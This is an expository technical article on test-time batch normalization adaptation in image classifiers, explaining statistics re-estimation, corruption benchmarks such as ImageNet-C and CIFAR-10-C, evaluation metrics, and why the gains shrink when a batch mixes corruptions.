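# Test-time batch normalization adaptation and its dependence on how corruption benchmarks are built

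## Batch normalization, corruption benchmarks and the measures used

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model while it is in use, with only unlabeled test data. For image classifiers, the form that needs the least computation adjusts batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales a network's internal signals using a mean and a variance. These statistics normally come from the training images. Statistics re-estimation replaces them with the mean and variance of the test images, or blends the two sets, and leaves every learned weight unchanged. Entropy minimization also adjusts some of the learned parameters to make predictions more confident. Around 2020, both methods raised accuracy on the standard benchmarks of corrupted images, which are ordinary photographs with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar damage. These benchmarks present one type of corruption at a time, with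 the classes well mixed. Images from a street camera won't necessarily meet either condition, and a good deal of later research examines how the gains change when these conditions don't hold.

### What the layer computes

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel (or feature map), with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. Networks process images in batches, so a layer's output has four axes: $N$ images, $C$ channels, and the height $H$ and width $W$ of each grid.

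Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that standardizes each channel separately. For channel $c$ it computes

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} x_{nchw}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}\left(x_{nchw}-\mu_c\right)^2,$$

and then

$$\hat{x}_{nchw} = \frac{x_{nchw}-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y_{nchw} = \gamma_c\,\hat{x}_{nchw}+\beta_c .$$

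The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the division stable when a channel hardly varies. The sums run over every image in the batch and every position in the grid, so 32 images with 14 × 14 grids give 6,272 values for each mean. The estimate is somewhat less precise than one from 6,272 independent values, since values from the same image resemble one another.

The network learns the scale $\gamma_c$ and offset $\beta_c$, called the affine parameters, along with its other weights. Ioffe and Szegedy added them because forcing every channel to mean zero and variance one could limit what the layer can represent. With $\gamma_c$ equal to the channel's standard deviation and $\beta_c$ equal to its mean, the layer returns its original input. Statistics re-estimation changes only the measured values $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$, while entropy minimization, in its standard form, also changes $\gamma_c$ and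 $\beta_c$.

### Why training and testing differ

During training the layer uses batch statistics, the mean and variance of the current batch, because recomputing them over the whole training set after every weight update would take far too much computation. The calculation also has to be part of the gradient step. When Ioffe and Szegedy computed the normalization outside it in early experiments, the model diverged. The normalization cancelled the effect of updates to one parameter, so that parameter kept growing while the loss stayed the same. Batch statistics also make an image's output depend on which other images share its batch. This randomness helps slightly in training because it discourages overfitting.

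At test time the same dependence is a nuisance. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output to depend on the input alone, so that a picture gets the same answer whatever company it arrives in. Their solution was to average the means and variances over many training batches, store the results, and use those from then on. Most software now keeps a running average during training instead. Either way the stored values are the training statistics, and with them in place the layer reduces to a fixed linear function of each value:

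$$y = a_c x + b_c, \qquad a_c = \frac{\gamma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad b_c = \beta_c - a_c\mu_c .$$

Wu and He (2018) conclude in *Group Normalization* that no normalization takes place at test time. If fog lowers every value in a channel by 3, the output falls by $3a_c$, and the next layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Other normalization layers compute their statistics from each image separately, so they do not depend on the batch. Layer normalization computes one mean and variance over all of an image's channels and positions. Instance normalization computes them over each channel separately. Group normalization divides the channels into groups, 32 by default, and computes a mean and variance within each. All three work the same way in training and testing and store no training statistics, so there is nothing to re-estimate. Batch normalization nevertheless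 remained common in image classifiers, partly because of its accuracy. When Wu and He trained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on the ImageNet photo collection with 32 images per processor, its error was 23.6% with batch normalization, 24.1% with group, 25.3% with layer and 28.4% with instance normalization.

### The origin of statistics re-estimation

Ioffe and Szegedy suggested at the end of their paper that recomputing a network's stored means and variances might be enough for it to cope with a new kind of data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* and called the method AdaBN. Domain adaptation is the problem of taking a model trained on one source of data, such as product photos from a shop's website, and making it work on another, such as webcam pictures of the same products.

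AdaBN grew out of a small experiment. Images of the same classes from two collections, Caltech-256 and Bing image search, were run through a trained network in batches of 64, each from one collection. A simple linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from, using only the means and variances in a single layer. This led to the hypothesis that a network's weights hold its knowledge of the labels, while the normalization statistics hold the traits of the domain. AdaBN therefore runs the target images through the network, computes each channel's mean and variance over them, and uses these in place of the training statistics. It requires no labels or tuning. On Office-31, a set of 31 object classes photographed in three settings, average accuracy rose modestly, from 75.5% to 76.7%.

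For problems with several domains, Li and colleagues standardized each image by the statistics of its own domain and specified that every training batch must come from a single domain. This was easy in their setting because the experimenter knew each image's domain. In 2020, two groups independently applied the idea to corrupted images and found large improvements. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues reported their results in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, and Nado, Padhy and colleagues reported theirs in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*.

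### How ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are made

The benchmarks in question are the work of Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. For ImageNet-C they took the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which cover 1,000 classes, and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
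- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, from barely visible to extreme, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the same set of 50,000 images. The benchmark holds out four further types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that researchers can tune their methods without using the test types. Nado and colleagues evaluated on all 19 types, or 95 copies.

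CIFAR-10-C applies the same procedure to the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. That test set has 10,000 images, exactly 1,000 per class according to the dataset card *CIFAR 10*. In each corruption file of the official release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the first 10,000 images are the test set at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are the test set at severity 5. All corruptions use the same label file because the underlying images are the same.

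Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the damage between images in each copy where they could, so that each picture has its own fog cloud, and they saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, which adds a little compression to every image. These details matter less than the fact that researchers score each copy separately. Schneider and colleagues, for instance, split the 50,000 images with one corruption and one severity into batches. **Every test batch therefore contains a single type of corruption at a single severity, with its classes shuffled and in roughly equal numbers.** A random batch of 200 from CIFAR-10-C holds about 20 images of each class, give or take about four, and a random batch of 64 from ImageNet-C holds about 62 different classes.

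Hendrycks and Dietterich tested fixed models, so the order and grouping of the test images could not affect the scores. A network that uses its training statistics gives the same output for an image whatever else is in the batch. Grouping does affect a method that computes its statistics from the batch, because a batch of mixed corruptions would give different statistics from a batch with only one. The most common protocol for models that adapt continually still presents one corruption at a time, as Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. The model receives 10,000 independently drawn images of each corruption on CIFAR-10-C, or 5,000 on ImageNet-C, before the next corruption begins.

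### Covariate shift and label shift

Papers on these methods usually describe corruption as covariate shift. Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ for the probabilities in training (the source) and in testing (the target). Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the probability of each label given the input stays the same:

$$p_s(x)\neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x).$$

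A textbook case of covariate shift is a network trained on clear-weather driving and then used in fog. The fog changes how a truck looks but not its correct label.

Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, while the appearance of each class stays the same:

$$p_s(y)\neq p_t(y), \qquad p_s(x\mid y)=p_t(x\mid y).$$

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate label shift with a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. An infected lung looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but many more patients are infected. They also note that vision systems are commonly trained on balanced classes, although classes in real tasks are rarely balanced.

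The definitions of covariate shift and label shift overlap. If every image has exactly one correct label, then $p(y\mid x)$ cannot change, so a stream with far more dogs than the training set satisfies both. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this as a degenerate case, though it is close to the usual situation in object recognition. Assuming covariate shift therefore does not guarantee that the classes are balanced. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are balanced by construction, since every corrupted copy of the clean test set keeps its labels.

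### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich measured errors against those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the fraction of images a model gets wrong on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}\times 100 .$$

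AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition, and lower is better. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7, but its scores on individual corruptions vary widely, from 57 on brightness to 89 on frosted glass blur. The 76.7 means that ResNet-50 makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, and it corresponds to an average accuracy of 39.2% on ImageNet-C, as measured by Schneider and colleagues. A ten-point fall in mCE is therefore a gain of less than ten points in accuracy. Papers usually report CIFAR-10-C results as plain accuracy or error.

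### Calibration error and Brier score

A classifier attaches a probability to each class, and the highest of these is its confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the frequency of being right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort $n$ predictions into $M$ equal-width bins by confidence, and compare average confidence with actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$:

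$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Suppose a model classifies 100 images and its predictions fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with average confidence 0.95, of which 48 are correct, so accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. The second has 40 predictions with average confidence 0.65, of which 28 are correct, so accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Across all 100 images, average confidence is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.76, a difference of 0.07. The ECE is larger because underconfidence in the second bin does not cancel overconfidence in the first.

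ECE has two weaknesses that matter when comparing papers. It depends on the number of bins, and Nado and colleagues used 10 for CIFAR-10-C but 30 for ImageNet-C. It can also be zero for a model whose predictions are useless. On ten balanced classes, a model that assigns 10% to every class on every image is right 10% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy.

The Brier score catches that case. For one image with true class $y$ and predicted probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, it is the squared distance between the prediction and the right answer:

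$$\text{BS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]\bigr)^2 ,$$

averaged over all test images. A perfect prediction scores 0 and a fully confident wrong one scores 2. The model that always answers 10% scores 0.90. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give a version divided by the number of classes, which alters the scale but not the ranking of models, so Brier scores from different papers may need converting before comparison. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that on average a model does best by reporting the true probabilities. Its drawback is that it mixes calibration with how well the predictions separate the classes. A method that raises accuracy can lower the Brier score even while its confidence becomes less trustworthy.

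## How re-estimating the statistics on test images works, and what it gained

### One batch through the network

When a trained network receives a batch of 64 photographs, all with the same fog corruption, the first convolution runs on all 64 images. The first normalization layer then standardizes each channel by its mean and variance over the 64 resulting grids, as it did with each batch in training. The output passes to the second convolution, the second normalization layer standardizes its channels the same way, and so on up to the classifier. This takes one forward pass and requires no labels or gradients.

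In the earlier example, fog lowered every value in a channel by 3. The batch mean then falls by 3 as well, so subtracting it removes the change completely. If the fog also halves the spread of the values, the standard deviation halves too, and the division restores the original spread. More generally, suppose a corruption turns each value $x$ into $sx+t$, with $s$ positive. If the same images without the corruption would have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, then (ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$)

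$$\frac{(sx+t)-(s\mu_c+t)}{s\,\sigma_c}=\frac{x-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}.$$

After the scale and offset, the channel has mean $\beta_c$ and standard deviation $|\gamma_c|$, as it did in training, so the next layer receives inputs in roughly the range it was trained on. Real corruptions are only partly removed this way. Noise, for example, changes every position by a different amount, and some of its effect reaches the next layer, where the same correction happens again. Li and colleagues pointed out that these shifts and scalings can combine into a complicated transformation of the image, because there is a nonlinear function between layers. They also considered removing the correlations between channels, but this requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is slow, and the matrix is singular when a batch has fewer images than the layer has channels, as is usually the case.

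In PyTorch, a common neural network library, the change takes a few lines of code that put the batch normalization layers in training mode and leave everything else in evaluation mode. Test images usually come in a fixed order, so Schneider and colleagues advise users to shuffle them first so that each batch's statistics average over many classes.

Estimating the statistics is harder when they come from a whole dataset that doesn't fit in memory, because a layer's inputs depend on how the earlier layers normalized theirs. Its statistics are correct only once the earlier layers' statistics are final. For their most exact estimates, Schneider and colleagues therefore split the network into stages and finalized the statistics of one stage before starting the next. A simpler option is to keep a running average over the test images seen so far. They found that the running average came close to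 the result for the full dataset even when the images arrived one at a time.

### Blending training and batch statistics

A mean computed from very few images is unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore combined the training statistics $\mu_s,\sigma_s^2$ with the statistics $\hat\mu_t,\hat\sigma_t^2$ of a test batch of $n$ images:

$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\hat\mu_t,\qquad
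\bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\hat\sigma_t^2 .$$

The layer gives the batch statistics weight $w$ and the training statistics the remaining $N/(N+n)$, so the training statistics count as much as $N$ extra images would. With $N=0$ the layer uses only the batch statistics, and as $N$ grows without limit it approaches ordinary batch normalization.

Suppose $N=16$ and $n=8$, so the training statistics have weight 2/3 and the batch statistics have weight 1/3. If a channel has a training mean of 0 and variance of 1, and a batch mean of 3 and variance of 4, the blended mean is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 3 = 1 and the blended variance is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. A value of 3, the batch mean, then normalizes to (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.4. It would normalize to 3 with the training statistics alone and to 0 with the batch statistics alone, so the blend corrects about half of the shift in this example.

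Schneider and colleagues recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. Their formula gives the batch more weight as it grows. With $N=16$, the batch gets 20% of the weight at 4 images and 94% at 256. Later work did not always find it necessary to change the weight with batch size. In *SPeaR*, Dip and Etemad (2026) tried batch weights of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 corruption benchmarks, and 50% gave the lowest error at every batch size from 4 to 256. However, their method also learns extra scales and offsets at test time, which may correct some of the error that the blend leaves.

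### The trade-off between bias and sampling error

To see which $N$ should work best, Schneider and colleagues analyzed a single channel whose values follow a normal distribution. They measured the error in the blended statistics with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into another. For two normal distributions the squared distance is simply

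$$W_2^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2 .$$

The relevant distance is between the blended statistics and the true statistics $\mu_t,\sigma_t^2$ of the corrupted images. Its expected value has no closed form, because it contains the average of a square root, so they derived a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is

$$L=\left(\sigma_t-\sqrt{(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2}\right)^{2}+\bigl[(1-w)(\mu_s-\mu_t)\bigr]^2+w^2\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n},$$

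where $w$ is again the weight of the batch.

The first term covers the error in the standard deviation. The middle term is bias, which grows with $N$ because the training mean pulls the blend further from the true mean. The last term is the sampling error from estimating a mean with only $n$ images, and it shrinks as $N$ increases. The upper bound adds a term for random variation in the estimated variance.

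Some numbers show how the balance moves. Take $n=8$ and let both standard deviations be 1. If the corruption shifts the mean by 3, the bound is 0.13 with batch statistics alone, 4.0 with $N=16$, and 9 with training statistics alone, so the training statistics are best left out. If the shift is only 0.3, the three values are 0.13, 0.05 and 0.09. Now the blend is best, and batch statistics alone are worse than no adaptation. **Re-estimation pays when the corruption moves the statistics by more than the error in measuring them.**

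The analysis is less useful for choosing an exact $N$. Minimizing the two terms for the mean gives $N=\sigma_t^2/(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$, whatever the batch size. But in the ResNet-50 measurements, the best $N$ tried rose with the batch size, from 16 for a single image to 128 for 64 images. Schneider and colleagues ignored the structure of deep networks to get the formula, and they report only a qualitative match. In practice, they picked $N$ using the held-out corruption types.

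Their analysis also assumes that classification error rises with the Wasserstein distance, and they checked this on ImageNet-C. The relationship was nearly linear within each family of corruptions (noise, blur, weather, digital). They fitted a line to the held-out corruption of each family and used it to predict the error of an unadapted ResNet-50 on the other corruptions in that family. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for noise, 7 for digital corruptions, and 11 for blur and weather. The distance can therefore give a rough warning of high error without labels, but fitting the line requires labelled images.

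### The accuracy results of 2020

Schneider and colleagues tested full and partial adaptation on ImageNet-C, adapting separately to each corruption and severity. Full adaptation replaced the training statistics with statistics computed over all 50,000 images. This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Partial adaptation blended the training statistics with statistics computed from eight images at a time. It achieved most of the same gain, reaching 65.0 mCE and 48.6% accuracy.

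They also tested 25 ready-made ImageNet networks with various designs, using batches of 2,000 images and no training statistics. All 25 improved, often by around ten points of mCE. Networks already trained to resist corruption improved as well. The mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with two data-augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, fell from 53.6 to 45.4, at the time the best result for that architecture. The main exception was a group of networks pre-trained on billions of Instagram photos, which gained almost nothing.

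Nado and colleagues reached 60.28 mCE with a ResNet-50 and batches of 100 images. Their method is almost identical to the one that reached 62.2, so the two-point difference probably comes mostly from the setup. They trained their own network and evaluated on all 19 corruption types instead of the standard 15.

In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the fewest images of the three groups. For each corruption and severity, they drew 32 images at random, computed the statistics once, and kept them fixed for the whole test. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%. On CIFAR-10-C, the eight networks they tested gained 5 to 11 points. The smallest gain was for ResNet-20, a small network, from 68.2% to 73.0%, and the largest was for a DenseNet, from 76.7% to 87.6%.

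Later replications agree with these results. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) reports that, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, statistics from the corrupted images gave the lowest error when the shift was large. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested a wide 28-layer network on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with batches of 200. Re-estimating the statistics raised accuracy by an average of 12.17 percentage points (95% interval 9.4 to 15.1).

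### How many images it takes

The table shows how batch size and $N$ interact, using the mCE that Schneider and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at selected settings. Without adaptation, the mCE is 76.7.

| Images per batch ($n$) | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
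| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 61.6 |

A single image gives an improvement of about five points, but only if the training statistics get most of the weight. With $N=1$, a single image produces an mCE of 117.8, which is worse than AlexNet. Without using the training statistics at all, it takes around eight images to match the unadapted network. The gains level off at about 16 to 32 images, and by 128 images the choice of $N$ hardly matters.

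Other experiments gave similar results. Benz and colleagues saw no significant improvement beyond 32 images when they tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. Nado and colleagues found only marginal gains above 100 images. In the replication by Guha Majumdar and Saha, average accuracy over six corruptions at severities 3 and 5 was 68.5% without adaptation, 82.3% with batches of 32, 83.4% with 128 and 83.6% with 512. Batches of 32 therefore gave about nine tenths of the gain from batches of 512.

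The numbers are this low partly because each image contributes a whole grid of values to every channel, and partly because a mean and a variance are easy to estimate. Methods that match more of the distribution need more data. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (2025) introduces one that aligns quantiles, the values below which given fractions of the data fall. Its lead over other methods was consistently larger with batches of 512 than with 128, because extreme quantiles are hard to estimate from a small batch.

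An image's normalization statistics can come from a batch that doesn't include it, as long as the images in that batch have the same kind of damage. Nado and colleagues stored the statistics from the first 500 images of each corruption and severity, then reused them for all later batches. Performance was only slightly worse than with fresh statistics for every batch. Similarly, Benz and colleagues got 64.9 mCE with a fixed sample of 32 images, compared with 64.5 in the table for fresh batches of 32 with $N=1$. Storing the statistics also makes each prediction independent of the rest of the batch again.

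### Large gains on noise, small losses on mild corruptions

The averages combine very different gains for different corruptions. In the CIFAR-10-C replication by Guha Majumdar and Saha, re-estimation raised accuracy by 25.9 points on noise, 14.4 on blur, 7.3 on digital corruptions and 4.6 on weather. The gain also grew with severity. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.4% at severity 1 and from 56.5% to 79.6% at severity 5. On the hardest case, impulse noise at severity 5, it rose from 27.1% to 63.7%.

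Accuracy fell in 7 of the 75 conditions. These were all mild changes in appearance, such as low-severity brightness, fog and contrast, on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, for instance 0.79 points on brightness at severity 1. They are expected from the bias and sampling analysis, because replacing the statistics mostly adds sampling error when the corruption has barely changed them.

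Smaller networks can lose much more accuracy. When Benz and colleagues tested ResNet-20 at severity 3, re-estimation lowered accuracy on brightness from 90.4% to 82.6% but raised it on Gaussian noise from 33.4% to 62.3%. They then trained a separate copy of the network on each corruption to estimate the best achievable accuracy. The copy trained on brightness reached 91.6%, so there had been almost nothing to gain. Re-estimation recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost to Gaussian noise, where the specially trained copy reached 87.6%. On Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and glass blur, the adapted network ended up about 25 points short of the copy trained on that corruption.

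Schneider and colleagues concluded from ImageNet-C that differences in mean and variance account for most of the loss on corrupted images. They also argued that the features a network relies on must still be present in these images, since accuracy recovers without any change to the weights. The recovery does show that useful features survive, but re-estimating the statistics still leaves nearly half of the loss for ResNet-20 on noise.

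Sampling error may not be the only reason for the losses. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* also reports that new statistics can lower accuracy, and hypothesizes that this happens because the weights were trained with statistics from one set of images but are now used with statistics from another. The paper does not settle whether adapting is worthwhile on a given new domain.

### Activations that leave the range seen in training

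Nado and colleagues gave the most detailed account of why the method works. They argue that an unadapted network fails because corruption pushes its internal values (activations) outside the range that occurred in training. The later layers were not trained on such inputs, so their outputs may not be sensible.

They looked for this in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C, recording each normalization layer's outputs for training and corrupted images. With training statistics, the corrupted images produced values well outside the training range in many channels. Using batch statistics instead brought the two distributions much closer together. They then measured how far the last hidden layer's activations had moved from those in training, for each corruption and severity. Accuracy was lower when the activations had moved further, and re-estimation brought them closer to the training distribution.

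That evidence is a correlation, and severe corruption could both shift the activations and destroy information in the image. In a more direct test, Nado and colleagues used batch statistics in only the last normalization layer and kept the training statistics in the others. The network did worse than with no adaptation. The earlier layers had already processed badly scaled inputs, and adjusting each channel's mean and variance at the end could not repair the result.

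Benz and colleagues divided their networks into thirds and re-estimated the batch normalization statistics in one third at a time. Adapting all layers of ResNet-56 raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 70.7% to 81.4%. Adapting only the first third gave 80.9%, the middle third 73.1% and the final third 70.9%. The first third was also the most effective one to adapt in most of the other networks they tried. This makes sense, since an early correction improves the inputs to every later layer.

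Nado and colleagues built a version of ResNet-20 with a single normalization layer, placed just before the final classifier, and re-estimating that layer's statistics kept most of the benefit. But this network was trained without normalization in its earlier layers, so those layers had no outdated statistics. The result shows that well-scaled inputs to the classifier are valuable in themselves, but not that the earlier layers of an ordinary network can be ignored.

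Putting the activations back in range is only a partial repair. Nado and colleagues found that, even after re-estimation, the channels varied together differently than in training. This is expected because the method treats each channel separately. The network was also less confident on corrupted images than on clean ones.

The mean and the variance don't contribute equally, and their effects differ between datasets. When Benz and colleagues updated only the variance in ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 81.6%, as good as updating both. Updating only the mean gave 71.7%, barely better than no adaptation. On ImageNet-C, updating either one alone lowered accuracy. ResNet-50 scored 39.2% with neither updated, 34.2% with only the variance, 37.2% with only the mean, and 48.7% with both. Benz and colleagues have no firm explanation for the difference between datasets.

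### Comparison with networks that have no training statistics

A network that stores no training statistics can't have outdated ones, so Schneider and colleagues tested whether such networks handle corrupted images better. They trained some networks with group normalization and others with Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights so that a deep network can train without normalization layers. The table shows mCE on the standard ImageNet-C, where each batch has one corruption.

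| Network | Batch norm, training statistics | Group norm | Fixup | Batch norm, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 67.6 | 58.0 |

Both alternatives beat unadapted batch normalization at every depth, but adapted batch normalization beat both by at least seven points. Schneider and colleagues suggest that corruption shifts the activations in all of these networks, but that with batch normalization the shift shows up in a few stored statistics that are easy to replace, while in the others it is spread through the learned weights.

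Adapted batch normalization has a less clear advantage over instance normalization on smaller images. Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 reached 83.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with instance normalization and 83.1% with adapted batch normalization. On ImageNet-C, the accuracies were 34.4% and 48.7%, respectively.

The large lead on ImageNet-C also depends on how the benchmark groups its images. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, group normalization and Fixup came out ahead.

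## What happens when a batch mixes corruptions

The shuffled test belongs to a wider argument about what the benchmark gains mean. The argument has four premises:

1. On ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, every test batch contains one corruption at one severity.
2. The batch statistics therefore describe that corruption.
3. This description produces the gain in accuracy.
4. A classifier in everyday use may not receive such batches.

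If all of this is true, the gains show how well a network does when someone has already sorted its images by corruption type. Researchers do score the benchmarks in single-corruption batches, but the other premises need evidence.

### Statistics from the right and the wrong corruption

Nado and colleagues stored statistics from one batch of 500 images and used them for all later batches. Their test supports the second premise, because the later batches shared only the corruption, its severity and the balanced mix of classes with the first.

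Schneider and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to each corruption separately and drew a two-dimensional map from the distances between the resulting statistics and the training statistics. Noise, blur and weather corruptions each formed a group, but the digital ones did not. They suggest this grouping might explain why training on Gaussian noise also protects a network against other kinds of noise.

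More direct evidence comes from *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki, 2026). They trained a ResNet-50 with labels on the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5, one after another. Before training on each new corruption, they adapted the network to a preview of 20,000 unlabelled images of it, so the network's statistics came from the new corruption. They then tested the network on the corruptions it had already learned.

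After training on Gaussian noise, the network classified 43.5% of images with that noise correctly. With batch normalization statistics from shot noise, which looks much the same, its accuracy was 40.4%. After two more rounds, training had covered three types of noise, and a network that had never adapted averaged 42.5% on them. With statistics from defocus blur, accuracy on the noisy images was 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Accuracy on the blurred images was also 0.1% with statistics from impulse noise, but 28.5% with their own statistics.

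The adaptation also changed some learned parameters, but most of the damage came from the statistics. Across six benchmarks, the drop in performance on the domain just learned nearly disappeared when each test batch contained a single domain and was normalized with its own mean and variance. Batch statistics therefore carry information about the corruption, and normalizing with statistics from a very different corruption can be worse than using statistics that aren't adapted to any corruption.

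### Pooled statistics in one channel

Suppose a fraction $\pi_k$ of the images in a batch have corruption $k$, and that in some channel these images have mean $m_k$ and variance $v_k$. The layer sees only the pooled values:

$$\mu=\sum_k \pi_k m_k,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_k \pi_k v_k+\sum_k \pi_k\,(m_k-\mu)^2 .$$

The last term is the spread between corruptions, which is zero in a single-corruption batch.

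Suppose a channel has a training mean of 0 and variance of 1, and each half of a batch has a different corruption. One corruption shifts the mean to +3 and the other to −3, while the variance within each half stays at 1. Normalizing the halves in separate batches would remove both offsets. In the mixed batch, however, the pooled mean is 0 and the pooled variance is 1 + 9 = 10, so the layer only divides by √10 ≈ 3.16. The two groups end up with means of +0.95 and −0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.32 each, so each offset is still three times its group's spread. The division returns the values to a range typical of training, but it also shrinks the differences between images with the same corruption, which the classifier needs, by the same factor.

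If the two corruptions instead move the mean to +2 and +4, the pooled mean is 3 and the pooled variance is 2, with 1 from the variance within each group and 1 from the difference between their means. After normalization, the groups have means of −0.71 and +0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Their means were two and four standard deviations from zero, and now each is one standard deviation away. The layer has removed the shared shift of 3 but left the difference between the corruptions.

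Pooled statistics can correct only the part of the shift that the corruptions in the batch share. The average squared shift equals the square of the average shift plus the variance of the shifts, and re-estimating the statistics on a mixed batch removes only the first term. With means of +2 and +4, the average squared shift is 10, and the layer removes 9 of it. With means of +3 and −3, it is 9, and the layer removes none. No other choice of mean and variance could make the two groups overlap, because the layer applies the same linear function to every image.

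Corruptions can also change the variance in opposite directions. In channels that respond to fine detail, noise tends to raise it and blur tends to lower it. If noise raises a channel's variance to 4 and blur lowers it to 0.25, with the mean unchanged, the pooled variance of an evenly split batch is about 2.1. After normalization, the noisy images have a standard deviation of 1.4 and the blurred ones 0.34, instead of the 1 that the next layer was trained on.

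### Shuffling ImageNet-C

Schneider and colleagues found that adaptation helped little on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints and on new backgrounds. They suspected that the method helps only when many images share a systematic shift. As a control, they shuffled the corruption types and severities of ImageNet-C together and adapted a ResNet-50 using only batch statistics. The table compares the results with those on the standard benchmark. Lower is better in both columns, but the units differ.

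| ResNet-50 with | Standard ImageNet-C (mCE) | Shuffled ImageNet-C (error, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch norm, training statistics | 76.7 | 61.1 |
| Batch norm, batch statistics | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Group norm | 72.4 | 57.3 |
| Fixup | 72.0 | 56.8 |

Adaptation raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the standard benchmark but by only 0.2 points on the shuffled images. The top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, fell only from 40.8% to 40.3%.

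The ranking also reversed, with adapted batch normalization beating group normalization by about ten points of mCE on the standard benchmark but doing worse by 3.6 points of error on the shuffled one. Image order cannot affect group normalization or Fixup, so the reversal comes entirely from batch normalization losing the gain it got from adaptation.

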